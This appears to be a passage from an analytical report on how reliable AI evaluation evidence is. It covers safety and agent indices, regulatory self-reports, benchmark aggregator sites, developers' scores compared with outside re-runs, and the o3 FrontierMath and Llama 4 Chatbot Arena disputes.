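The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on what they do about safety as well as what they disclose. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts gave letter grades for the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. Anthropic came top with a C+ and the French company Mistral came last with an F.

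This index is stronger than a tally of company statements because it draws on a range of sources. Four indicators use safety benchmarks from outside groups, and journalists supplied information about practices that companies had not disclosed. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy looks reasonable, but the institute weighed it against Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

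The reviewers had to rely on the companies, though, for most information about what happens inside them. The institute acknowledges that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation.

Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. They also received the five highest overall scores, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or their answers may have filled gaps that reviewers would otherwise have marked down. Answering also counts directly, as one of the ten indicators for information sharing. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The published grades do not show how much of the fall was due to its not answering.

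Readers can't easily tell which grades rest on companies' survey answers alone. The survey covers whistleblowing, outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams. The institute highlights survey answers in its evidence sheets, so readers can trace an answer to an indicator. But the reviewers graded whole areas, so readers can't tell from a C+ how much any one answer counted. Only one indicator, participation in the survey, depends on the survey by definition. Answers probably matter most on subjects that companies rarely write about, such as how they monitor their own models internally.

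The 2026 survey also asked companies to describe their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. This should make it harder for them to present a dependent contractor as an independent tester, although the companies still describe these ties themselves.

The institute takes some of its evidence from other trackers. To grade companies' safety frameworks, it used indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings, and consulted the evidence SaferAI had collected, but its reviewers did their own scoring. If both organisations rate a framework poorly, their judgements are separate but rest partly on the same evidence, so a mistake in that evidence could affect both.

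### Recording what is missing

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, using public information and corrections from developers. They opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could, but they did not test performance or safety.

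In the index, "None found" means that the researchers found no public information, and "None" means that they confirmed something was absent. The difference matters because a company may have run a safety test without publishing it. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) had no public information, while only about 8% of fields in the rest of the index were empty. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. They found information in all eight safety fields for Anthropic's Claude Code, but in only one for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus.

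Developers had four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter replied, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The other entries may well be right, since a second annotator reviewed each one, but the lack of substantive comments doesn't mean that the developers confirmed them.

A field can be filled in on little evidence. Readers know only from the software company HubSpot that an outside firm, PacketLabs, tested the security of its agents, and HubSpot gives no method or results. Staufer and colleagues' entry for Perplexity's browser agent is more informative because it includes a conflict that Perplexity might have left out if it had filled in the form itself. Perplexity publishes the names that its web crawlers use to identify themselves, but Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, documented undeclared crawlers that used generic names to get around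 blocks.

### Developers' reports and outside studies of social impact

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers and outsiders publish on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label and moderate data. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored the level of detail from 0 (none) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

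Outsiders appear more than three times as thorough, but the two groups entered the sample in different ways. Each release report gets a score on all seven topics, with a zero for any it leaves out. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study nearly always has something to report on its own topic and gets no zeros for the others. Papers from the literature search also had to be peer-reviewed, which probably favours detailed ones. Reuel and colleagues adjusted for the year, the type of organisation and whether the model was open, but those adjustments do not remove this difference in sampling.

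According to the paper's appendix, release reports had nothing on a topic in 873 of 1,302 cases, or 67%. A rough correction is to exclude those cases, which raises the reports' average from about 0.56 to about 1.7. Developers' later publications are a fairer comparison with the outside studies, because both entered the sample in much the same way.

| Source | Average detail (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Release reports, all seven topics | 0.56 |
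| Release reports, only the topics they cover | 1.7 |
| Developers' later publications | 2.0 |
| Outside sources | 2.6 |

That fairer comparison narrows the gap from 1.9 points to about 0.6, so selection could explain around two-thirds of the original gap. Topic choice does not seem to explain much of the rest. Sensitive content, the most common topic in both groups, accounts for 44% of the scores for developers' later publications and 51% of the scores for outside sources. Outside sources do seem to give more detail, but how much more is uncertain. The roughly 2,700 outside scores come from at most 231 sources, because one study can cover many models, and a few large, careful studies could have raised the average. The scores also measure only how fully a source describes an evaluation.

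The zeros still matter to a buyer who has only the release report, which typically has nothing on two-thirds of these topics. Outside studies can fill some of the gaps. For example, anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but testing will not reveal what the company paid its data workers. Only 8% of release reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and the sample contained no outside scores on it.

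Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report with authority on where training data came from, who moderated it, what the model cost and what infrastructure it used. Even developers may lack some of the facts. One person interviewed for the study complained that some compute providers will not reveal a data centre's zip code, which makes emissions harder to estimate. Another said that companies often run social impact evaluations only if these help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

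### Official registers and forms

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. The code of practice that accompanies the Act includes a standard form on which developers answer questions about training data, compute and energy use. Most of this information is for regulators, who can request it, and for businesses that build on the model. Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires little disclosure to the public, although developers must publish a summary of their training data.

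Unlike the researchers behind the indices, the European Commission has legal power to check the answers, but a completed form is still a self-report until the Commission uses that power. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine a company for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

The Act also provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers enter the information themselves, and for most high-risk uses they also assess their own compliance, so an entry does not mean the system has official approval. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

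California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models have to publish a transparency report with each new model, and the largest developers also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. No official approves the report before it is published. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Life Institute also lists laws from New York and Illinois among the state rules in force or due to take effect.

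Penalties can make a self-report better evidence even if nobody checks it. In the earlier invented example, there was a 0.3 probability that a developer whose model was not capable would still have a high score to report. If the threat of a fine cut that to 0.2, the same report would raise a reader's belief that the model is capable to about 82% instead of 75%. But the fine deters only false or misleading statements, so it does little to discourage a company from honestly reporting the result of a badly designed test.

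### The case for asking

The people who build indices argue that getting companies to disclose information is a contribution in itself. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which is good evidence for this. These disclosures accounted for roughly half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha. Wan and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would improve their security practices. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they protected their models' weights from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures, partly because the researchers had asked.

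A disclosure like this is still a self-report, but unlike another copy of a benchmark score, it gives outsiders information they did not have before. It also puts a specific claim on record that journalists, former employees and regulators could later disprove.

However, companies may learn to tailor their disclosures to the scorers. The researchers supplied sample answers in 2025, and almost every disclosure from IBM followed their format. This makes reports easier to compare, but IBM's score of 95 partly reflects its skill at filling in the form. Companies can also withdraw information. AI21 Labs gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025.

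Bommasani and colleagues cite audits of face recognition software as a precedent for their index. In 2017 outside researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, a second audit found that all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as the original three had in 2017. This is evidence that outside scrutiny can change what companies do. But in both audits the researchers tested the software themselves, so they did not have to rely on the companies' own claims of improvement.

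## Benchmark databases and comparison sites

People who run a benchmark database can test models themselves, copy published scores, or let outsiders submit scores. Many sites do more than one of these, so a score the site measured can appear beside one that a company reported for its own model. Readers can tell the two apart only if the site shows who ran each test.

### Where four sites get their scores

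Artificial Analysis runs its own tests. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) lists it among the websites that "release what they run". The site publishes scores on benchmarks such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, along with overall indices, prices and response times. The scores are easier to compare because one organisation tested all the models, although they can share errors with developers' scores on the same benchmarks.

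Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has a benchmarking hub that combines results from its own tests with results from outside leaderboards and developers. Batzner and colleagues group Epoch with Artificial Analysis, while *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the hub as aggregating scores across hundreds of models. Each description fits part of the hub. Epoch also calculates an overall capability index, but readers can't tell from a model's index value alone whose tests it is based on.

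Epoch AI lets anyone reuse its data if they credit the source and authors. If a reuser credits only Epoch for a score that a developer reported, the score will look like a third-party result. Epoch also warns that its plain CSV download does not fully preserve the relationships between records, so reusers could more easily lose track of a score's origin.

LLM Stats relies much more on developers' own scores. The site has 500,000 monthly users, according to a founder's profile in Y Combinator's *LLM Stats*. However, for coding, LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models* compares self-reported scores with what it calls hard evidence, which consists of verified benchmarks, community leaderboards and votes in the site's own coding arena. It counts 193 models with claims but only 89 with hard evidence.

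Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weights models, stores scores in each model's repository, the folder that holds its files. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, these scores automatically appear on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. A buyer who checks the leaderboard to confirm the score on the model's page may therefore be reading the same file twice. Other sites can copy the rankings, since Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains how to download them with a short program.

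The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, explains that a feature called Community Evals lets anyone propose a score for any model, but the model's author can reject the proposal or hide the result. A developer could therefore display a good outside score and hide a bad one. If the person who ran the test also submits the result to the coalition's database, a badge beside the score links to the full record. Readers can then see who ran the test, but not which other results the developer has hidden.

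### A census of published scores

Reuel and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the study of social impact evaluations, studied how well people document scores and how often more than one party reports them. They started with Every Eval Ever, the coalition's database of test logs, leaderboards and scores from papers. They then matched different names for the same model or benchmark and added background information on each.

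On 4 June 2026 the researchers' collection covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations. This report uses the total of 101,955 results given in the paper's main text, though the abstract gives 101,843. The researchers grouped the results into 50,461 entries, each for one model on one benchmark under one scoring rule.

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Only one party reports the score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
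| At least one basic test setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 entries |
| Basic settings present in developers' rows | 0.0% | 180 pairs with both kinds of row |
| Basic settings present in third-party rows | 16.6% | the same 180 pairs |
| Parties' scores diverge | 7.2% | about 900 pairs with several parties |
| Parties' scores diverge | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores from several organisations |

The first row matters most to a buyer. Nearly every pair in the collection has only one report, so there is no second one to check it against.

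The collection contains only published scores that people have submitted or scraped, so it is not a random sample, and it leans towards English-language benchmarks and the largest models. It has about a quarter as many models as Batzner and colleagues counted in the underlying database a month earlier. A second report of a score could easily exist outside the collection. For example, the researchers list only OpenAI as having reported a GPT-5 score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, is not among the source organisations that Batzner and colleagues list, so the collection may lack Epoch's results.

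### Missing settings and missing records

For ordinary benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues checked for only two settings: the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, and the maximum output length. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of entries and the maximum length from 95.6%. For tests of AI agents, they also checked for the supporting software, the plan for the run and the limits on it. The plan and the limits were missing every time.

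These figures cover only what is in the database, which may be less than what the tester published. HELM, a test suite from Stanford, records both basic settings in its logs, and the database's HELM converter copies them. But contributors can also take HELM scores from the public leaderboard, as they did for one of the paper's worked examples, and a leaderboard's summary file can lack settings that are in the logs. The same test could therefore count as well or badly documented depending on which file someone uploaded.

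The same problem affects the comparison between developers and outsiders, because developers' scores often come from announcements and model cards, while outsiders' scores are more likely to come from software logs that record settings automatically. Both groups reported on the same 180 pairs, so developers can't look worse merely because they chose different benchmarks. There is also good reason to think part of the gap is real, since the 2025 transparency index found that few companies released what others would need to repeat their tests.

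Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark has only three of the 28 documentation fields they looked for, or 10.7%. They drew most of the fields from automatically written descriptions, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. In their profile of GPT-5, benchmarks with a description scored 93% and those without one scored 11%. The low median therefore mainly shows that two-thirds of the benchmarks had no matching description. Their creators may have documented many of them well elsewhere.

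The figures also change as the collection grows. The project's home page, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, later reported that 78% of 134,652 entries had a missing setup item, down from 96.5%. The coalition had changed its checklist, so the drop does not show that testers had become more open. Its guide for officials, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, still says that only about 3% of scores have complete setup documentation, while the home page implies 22%. An official who quotes either figure should give the date, as the guide recommends.

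### Two figures for disagreement

Reuel and colleagues count two scores as divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the scale, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They report divergence in 7.2% of pairs with several parties, but in 51.9% of groups of scores from several organisations.

The 7.2% and 51.9% figures differ because they have different denominators. The 7.2% is about 65 of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs that had reports from more than one party. The 51.9% is 94 of 181 groups, each containing scores for the same model, benchmark and metric. One pair can contain several groups because a benchmark may have several metrics or parts.

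The 181 groups can cover at most 181 pairs, so at least 700 of the roughly 900 pairs were not part of that comparison. They still count towards the 7.2% figure as pairs without a divergence. For a buyer who wants to know how often two reports agree when they have been compared, 51.9% is the better guide.

It is still a rough guide. The 5-point threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a 30-question test, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points. Some of the disagreements may also be between scores on different benchmarks. When the researchers checked 200 benchmark names that their software had matched, only 77.4% were right. Matching errors can create a false disagreement by confusing two benchmarks, or hide a real second report by splitting one benchmark into two.

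The paper's text says that six models had divergent scores on MMLU-Pro, but its screenshot of the project's website shows 82 out of 172. The screenshot may come from a different date or reflect a different definition of a source.

### Whether a copy can count as a second report

If OpenAI publishes a score for GPT-5 and LLM Stats copies it, the researchers may or may not count this as two parties, depending on how they define a party. The paper has three versions.

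| What makes a second party | Where the paper uses it | Would the copy count? |
|---|---|---|
| Another record | formula for the multi-party flag | yes |
| Another relationship to the developer, such as third-party | formula for divergence between parties | only if its label differs from the original's |
| Another organisation | examples for GPT-5 and MMLU-Pro | yes |

The formula for the multi-party flag is the weakest of the three because it would count one organisation that submitted two records as two parties. But the headline figure of 98.2% was probably not calculated this way. The collection has about two results per entry, so if only 1.8% of entries had more than one record, those entries would need to hold an average of nearly 60 each. The figure makes much more sense as the share of entries with results from only one organisation.

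The divergence figure may rest on the second definition, since its 181 groups almost match the 180 pairs that had both a developer's report and an outsider's. If so, the 51.9% describes disagreement between developers and outsiders and leaves out disagreement between outside testers. But the match could be a coincidence, and the paper calls the groups "multi-organization".

None of the three definitions covers where a score originally came from. The examples treat LLM Stats as an organisation in its own right, alongside sites that run their own tests. Batzner and colleagues keep a separate record for each run and leave analysts to remove duplicates. Their software warns about duplicate records, but a developer's score and a copy of it on another site can have different source details even though they are the same measurement.

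A copy could also carry the wrong label. Contributors supply the label that identifies the tester as the developer or a third party. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* shows that in July 2026, a month after the census, a proposed correction to the labels on LLM Stats scores was still awaiting approval. The correction would base the label on who ran the test and record LLM Stats separately as the aggregator. A more general complaint about inconsistent labels was also unresolved. It is unclear from the summary whether the uncorrected labels had presented developers' scores as third-party results or the reverse.

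Research papers could be a larger source of confusion. In May, the underlying database listed alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing papers, as the source organisation for 71% of its runs. The papers' authors presumably ran the tests, and some were probably testing their own models. It is unclear how many of these runs entered the census.

Removing the possible copies would leave more pairs with a single source, so the true headline figure for this collection would be at least 98.2%, apart from errors in matching names.

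Agreement between parties is harder to interpret because two identical scores could be separate measurements, or one could be a copy of the other. If 20 of the 87 groups that agreed contained only copies, for example, the disagreement rate among the rest would be 94 out of 161, or 58%. Copying can also create false disagreements if someone mistypes a number or copies a score for an older version of a model. Reuel and colleagues did not test for either effect.

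The labels matter more for individual models. In its guide for officials, the coalition suggests that they state the percentage of a model's results that "come from independent evaluators", and its home page labels 92% of all entries third-party. An official who follows the advice could cite developers' own claims as independent evidence, which is the claim laundering that the coalition built the site to prevent.

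### Evidence from putting copies side by side

A site that copies scores can still add information by arranging them so that readers can compare them and see which are missing. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the project leaves a cell empty when a developer has not published a score, and shows first-party and third-party results side by side without merging them. Averaging the two would hide any disagreement between them and that only one came from a third party.

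This arrangement makes conflicts easy to find. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, LLM Stats lists GPT-5 at 84.7% and Artificial Analysis lists it at 98.9%. A reader who saw only one of these sites would have no reason to doubt its number. The two sites may have used different setups, or one score may belong to the larger MATH benchmark, from which the 500 problems come. On MMLU-Pro, QwQ-32B has 76.4% from Artificial Analysis, 70.4% from a third source, and 12.0% from a leaderboard that Hugging Face ran. Since the other two scores are much higher, the 12.0% probably reflects a setup that did not suit the model.

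Collected scores also show where outsiders have tested least. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of reporting on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Agent scores depend heavily on the tools and limits in a test, so outside re-runs of agent benchmarks would be especially useful.

The low figure for safety is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only the benchmarks in the database, which may never include a company's private safety tests. The coalition also treats a developer's silence about a safety benchmark as information, but an empty cell may only mean that nobody added a published result to the database. The AI Agent Index uses a more careful label, "None found".

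LLM Stats looks for selective reporting more directly. It combines each model's self-reported scores into one number and its hard evidence into another, for the 49 coding models with enough of both. The two numbers have a correlation of 0.79, so models with high self-reported scores generally do well on the hard evidence too. The site then fits a line through the 49 points and describes models above it as over-claiming.

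That description overstates what the method can show. A best-fit line nearly always has some points above it, even if every developer reported its scores honestly. If all developers exaggerated by the same amount, the line would shift by that amount too, and no developer would stand out. The method can show which models have unusually high claimed scores compared with others, but not whether claims are too high overall. LLM Stats does caution that its results are "risk signals, not accusations".

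Its table of coverage is more useful. For ten models that it considers risky, LLM Stats shows which of five kinds of coding have self-reported scores, hard evidence, both or neither:

| Evidence available | Number of cells, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Self-reported scores only | 21 |
| Hard evidence only | 15 |
| Neither | 14 |
| Both | 0 |

For these ten models, the developers' scores and the outside evidence never cover the same kind of coding. Nine of the models have developers' scores for software repair, but none has outside evidence on it. The outside evidence for all ten covers web and visual coding. A model that is better at repairing software than at building web pages could therefore look as if its developer had exaggerated. An outside run of a software-repair benchmark would test the developers' claims much more directly than further votes on web pages.

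## Developers' scores compared with outside re-runs

Researchers can check whether developers' scores are inflated by collecting matched pairs of scores for the same model on the same benchmark, one from the developer and one from somebody else. The gaps within pairs should average about zero if developers report accurately, while with inflated scores the developer's number should be higher on average.

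Few developers provide such comparisons themselves. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Developers re-ran the rival models under a single evaluation setup in eight of the reports, and copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports in 22. Only eight reports included any third-party evaluation.

### What a gap can reveal

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can solve 60% of the kind of problem a benchmark covers. Leaked questions add 12 points to its score and the developer's carefully tuned prompts add 3 more, so the developer reports 75%. An outside laboratory using ordinary prompts gets 72%, because the leak also adds 12 points to its score. The 3-point gap shows the effect of the tuning but not of the leak, which raised both scores equally. A wrong answer key or a poor choice of questions would also affect both scores equally,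 so the gap wouldn't show those problems either.

The meaning of a gap between the developer's score and the outsider's also depends on how closely the outsider copied the developer's setup. If the prompts, tools and number of attempts were identical, a gap too large to be chance suggests that someone misreported a number or that the two parties tested different versions of the model. But developers rarely publish enough detail for an exact copy, so outsiders mostly use a standard setup of their own. A gap can then mean that the developer's setup inflated the model's score or that the outsider's setup kept the model from performing as well as it could.

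### How far the setup moves a score

On a simple test, the setup may matter little. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI compared four software packages that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The packages used different prompt wording and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried various prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could produce on so few questions.

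Scores on tests of agents are much more sensitive to the test setup. An agent works through a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Epoch found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

Reiter's *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter concluded that OpenAI had gamed the test, though he conceded that its changes to the setup could perhaps be justified. The gap could have arisen without OpenAI misreporting anything. Still, a company misleads readers about the ranking if it compares its result from the most flattering setup with rivals' results from ordinary ones.

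Outsiders' scores can also be too low. Several companies host each popular open-weight model, and Epoch ran the same models through different hosts. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch counted as failures for this experiment. When Epoch ran gpt-oss on Amazon's Bedrock through an intermediary, OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting did not get through, so all three levels scored the same. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

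Hosts also handled a newly released model noticeably worse than established ones. A re-run is therefore most likely to understate a model's performance in the first few days after release, when buyers most want an outside score. This bias can occur even when the tester is entirely independent of the developer.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published scores for eight models, one from each developer:

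| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
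| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch tested each gap separately, found none statistically significant and concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. But with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap had to exceed roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant, so the tests could have missed a developer adding 3 points to its score.

Averaging the gaps is a more sensitive check. The average excludes Mistral Large, because Mistral had not published a GPQA score and Epoch used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Of the seven remaining self-reported scores, six are higher than Epoch's, and the average gap is 1.1 points. If the errors in Epoch's scores are independent, that average has a standard error of about 1.0, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 3.1. These data are consistent with developers adding nothing to their scores or adding 2 or 3 points.

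The standard errors are probably too large for judging these gaps, though. They are about the size expected if the 198 questions were a random draw from a larger pool. Luck in that draw affects the developer's and Epoch's scores alike, so most of it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The gaps do vary less than the standard errors imply, with a standard deviation of only 1.0. Using that standard deviation instead narrows the interval to between 0.2 and 2.1 points, which may indicate a small real bias.

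A six-to-one split is only weak evidence, because seven tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven about one time in eight. A one-point bias would not have to mean dishonesty, because developers know which settings suit their own models.

### 194 pairs from three databases

Sam Donahue, a fellow of the research programme SPAR, made a much larger comparison and found a much larger gap. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) reports that developers' scores were on average 5.0 points higher than outside ones across 194 pairs (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The difference between US and Chinese developers was not significant. This is some evidence against the idea that Chinese developers exaggerate more, but it does not show that the two groups are equal.

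Donahue ran no new tests. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes how a language model matched scores from Artificial Analysis, LLM Stats and Epoch AI, which label models and benchmarks differently. If its confidence in a match was below 85%, Donahue's software queried it three more times and accepted the match if the answers agreed, though three answers from the same model can easily share an error. A wrong match might compare two versions of a model, and the gap between their scores would look like exaggeration by the developer.

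The 353 scores from Epoch's database also include 177 that developers reported themselves. If any of these were used as the outside score in a pair, the pair compared a developer with itself, and the gap would be near zero. That would make the average gap too low, whereas wrong matches could make it too high or too low.

If the 194 pairs are independent, an interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 1 point for Epoch's seven. Differences in setup, mismatched versions, and short benchmarks on which luck matters a lot could all cause that much variation, but a uniform habit of adding 5 points would not. The pairs are probably not independent, since one model can appear on several benchmarks, so the true uncertainty is likely to be larger.

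The methods page appears to contradict the mean gap of 5.0 points. Its example is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to the developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The page describes this 0.2-point gap as "typical of the overall mean over-reporting bias". That description may be left over from an earlier draft. Alternatively, most gaps may be small, with a minority of very large ones raising the mean, which would fit the rightward skew that Donahue reports.

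Other figures differ between pages. The home page gives 447 models, 291 benchmarks and a p-value of 0.29 for the comparison of US and Chinese developers, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 449, 350 and 0.13. These differences don't reverse any conclusion, but they are a reason to treat the 5.0 as provisional. Donahue's own audit lists 27 methodological problems, including a tendency to select reasoning versions of models and an arbitrary threshold for outliers.

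Both averages could be right even though they differ, because the two comparisons used different methods. Epoch chose one benchmark that is easy to run and each developer's best model, and did the outside runs itself. Donahue covered 15 benchmarks and took most of the outside scores from a site that tests every model in a standard way, which may not produce each model's best score.

The two studies suggest that buyers can usually expect an outside re-run of a simple multiple-choice test to come within a few points of the developer's score. Buyers have much less reason to expect this for tests with tools, scaffolds or several attempts. An average is also a poor guide to any one score, and the best-known disputes involve gaps far larger than 5 points.

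### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, where most rivals solved about 2%. Mark Chen of OpenAI said the company got this result "in aggressive test-time compute settings", which means it let the model do an unusually large amount of computation on each problem (Candid.Technology, *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*).

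Epoch AI built FrontierMath, which OpenAI had commissioned. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. Epoch received permission shortly before the o3 announcement, and did not explain until later that OpenAI had access to the data. OpenAI had already received many of the problems and solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch kept a separate set private. The 25% was therefore OpenAI's own report of its score on a test that it had paid for and could largely see. A reader who knew only that an outside group had written the questions could easily have thought the result more independent than it was.

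A similar gap had already appeared for o3-mini, a smaller model. A commenter on the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that it was hard to tell how well the model did because OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch 11%.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch published a score of about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computation, or that the problems were different, since the set had grown from 180 to 290. OpenAI's score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained the original problems and the public o3 had solved the same 45, it would have scored 15.5% even if it had failed every new one. On that assumption, at least some of the drop must come from the computation, the scaffold or the model rather than the new problems.

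The model had also changed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that the December score came from a prerelease version. The article's advice to check version numbers was sensible, but it came four months late for anyone who had relied on the original comparison of 25% with 2%. Nobody had shown that OpenAI's figure was false, but it described a model and a level of computation that customers did not get in April. Chen's qualification was the easiest part of the claim to leave out.

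### Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

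An Arena score is a third-party evaluation because strangers cast the votes, but developers could still influence the result by choosing which model to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected data from the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, plus 16 more on a separate leaderboard for vision. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 private versions then published one model, which ranked second. Visitors to the leaderboard did not see the other versions' scores.

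Singh and colleagues note that the Arena also did not guarantee that the model it ranked was the one people could use. Surge AI, which sells human data for training and testing models, says that Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick specifically for the leaderboard, and that this version answered simple questions with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

Testing many versions of a model raises the best score even if all of them are equally good, because each score includes random error and the highest is likely to be one that erred upward. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if those are 95% intervals. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical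 copies would on average score about 22 points above its true level.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who chooses the best of many scores is exploiting that noise. LMArena's better argument is that the advantage from luck shrinks as new visitors vote. It estimates that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain then falls towards zero.

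LMArena was also right to object to the researchers' simulation. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. The size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, and LMArena says the researchers chose that amount arbitrarily.

Real versions of a model do differ, so part of the gain from choosing among them would last. In a second experiment, two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena considers this a proper use of the site because it helps developers find their best model. But it identifies the version that Arena visitors like best, and they may well prefer one for its emojis.

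In an earlier reply, which the programmer Willison quotes, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing because it ignored the main complaint, that developers can see the private scores before deciding what to release. LMArena now plans to mark a score as provisional if the developer tested more than ten versions at once, until 2,000 new votes have come in after release. This would remove most of the luck in the score, but readers still would not learn how the rejected versions scored.

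The two sides also argued about whether the Arena favours large companies. Singh and colleagues found that no academic laboratory had tested models privately. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as its capacity allows. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since most of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and LMArena depends on the leaderboard's reputation.

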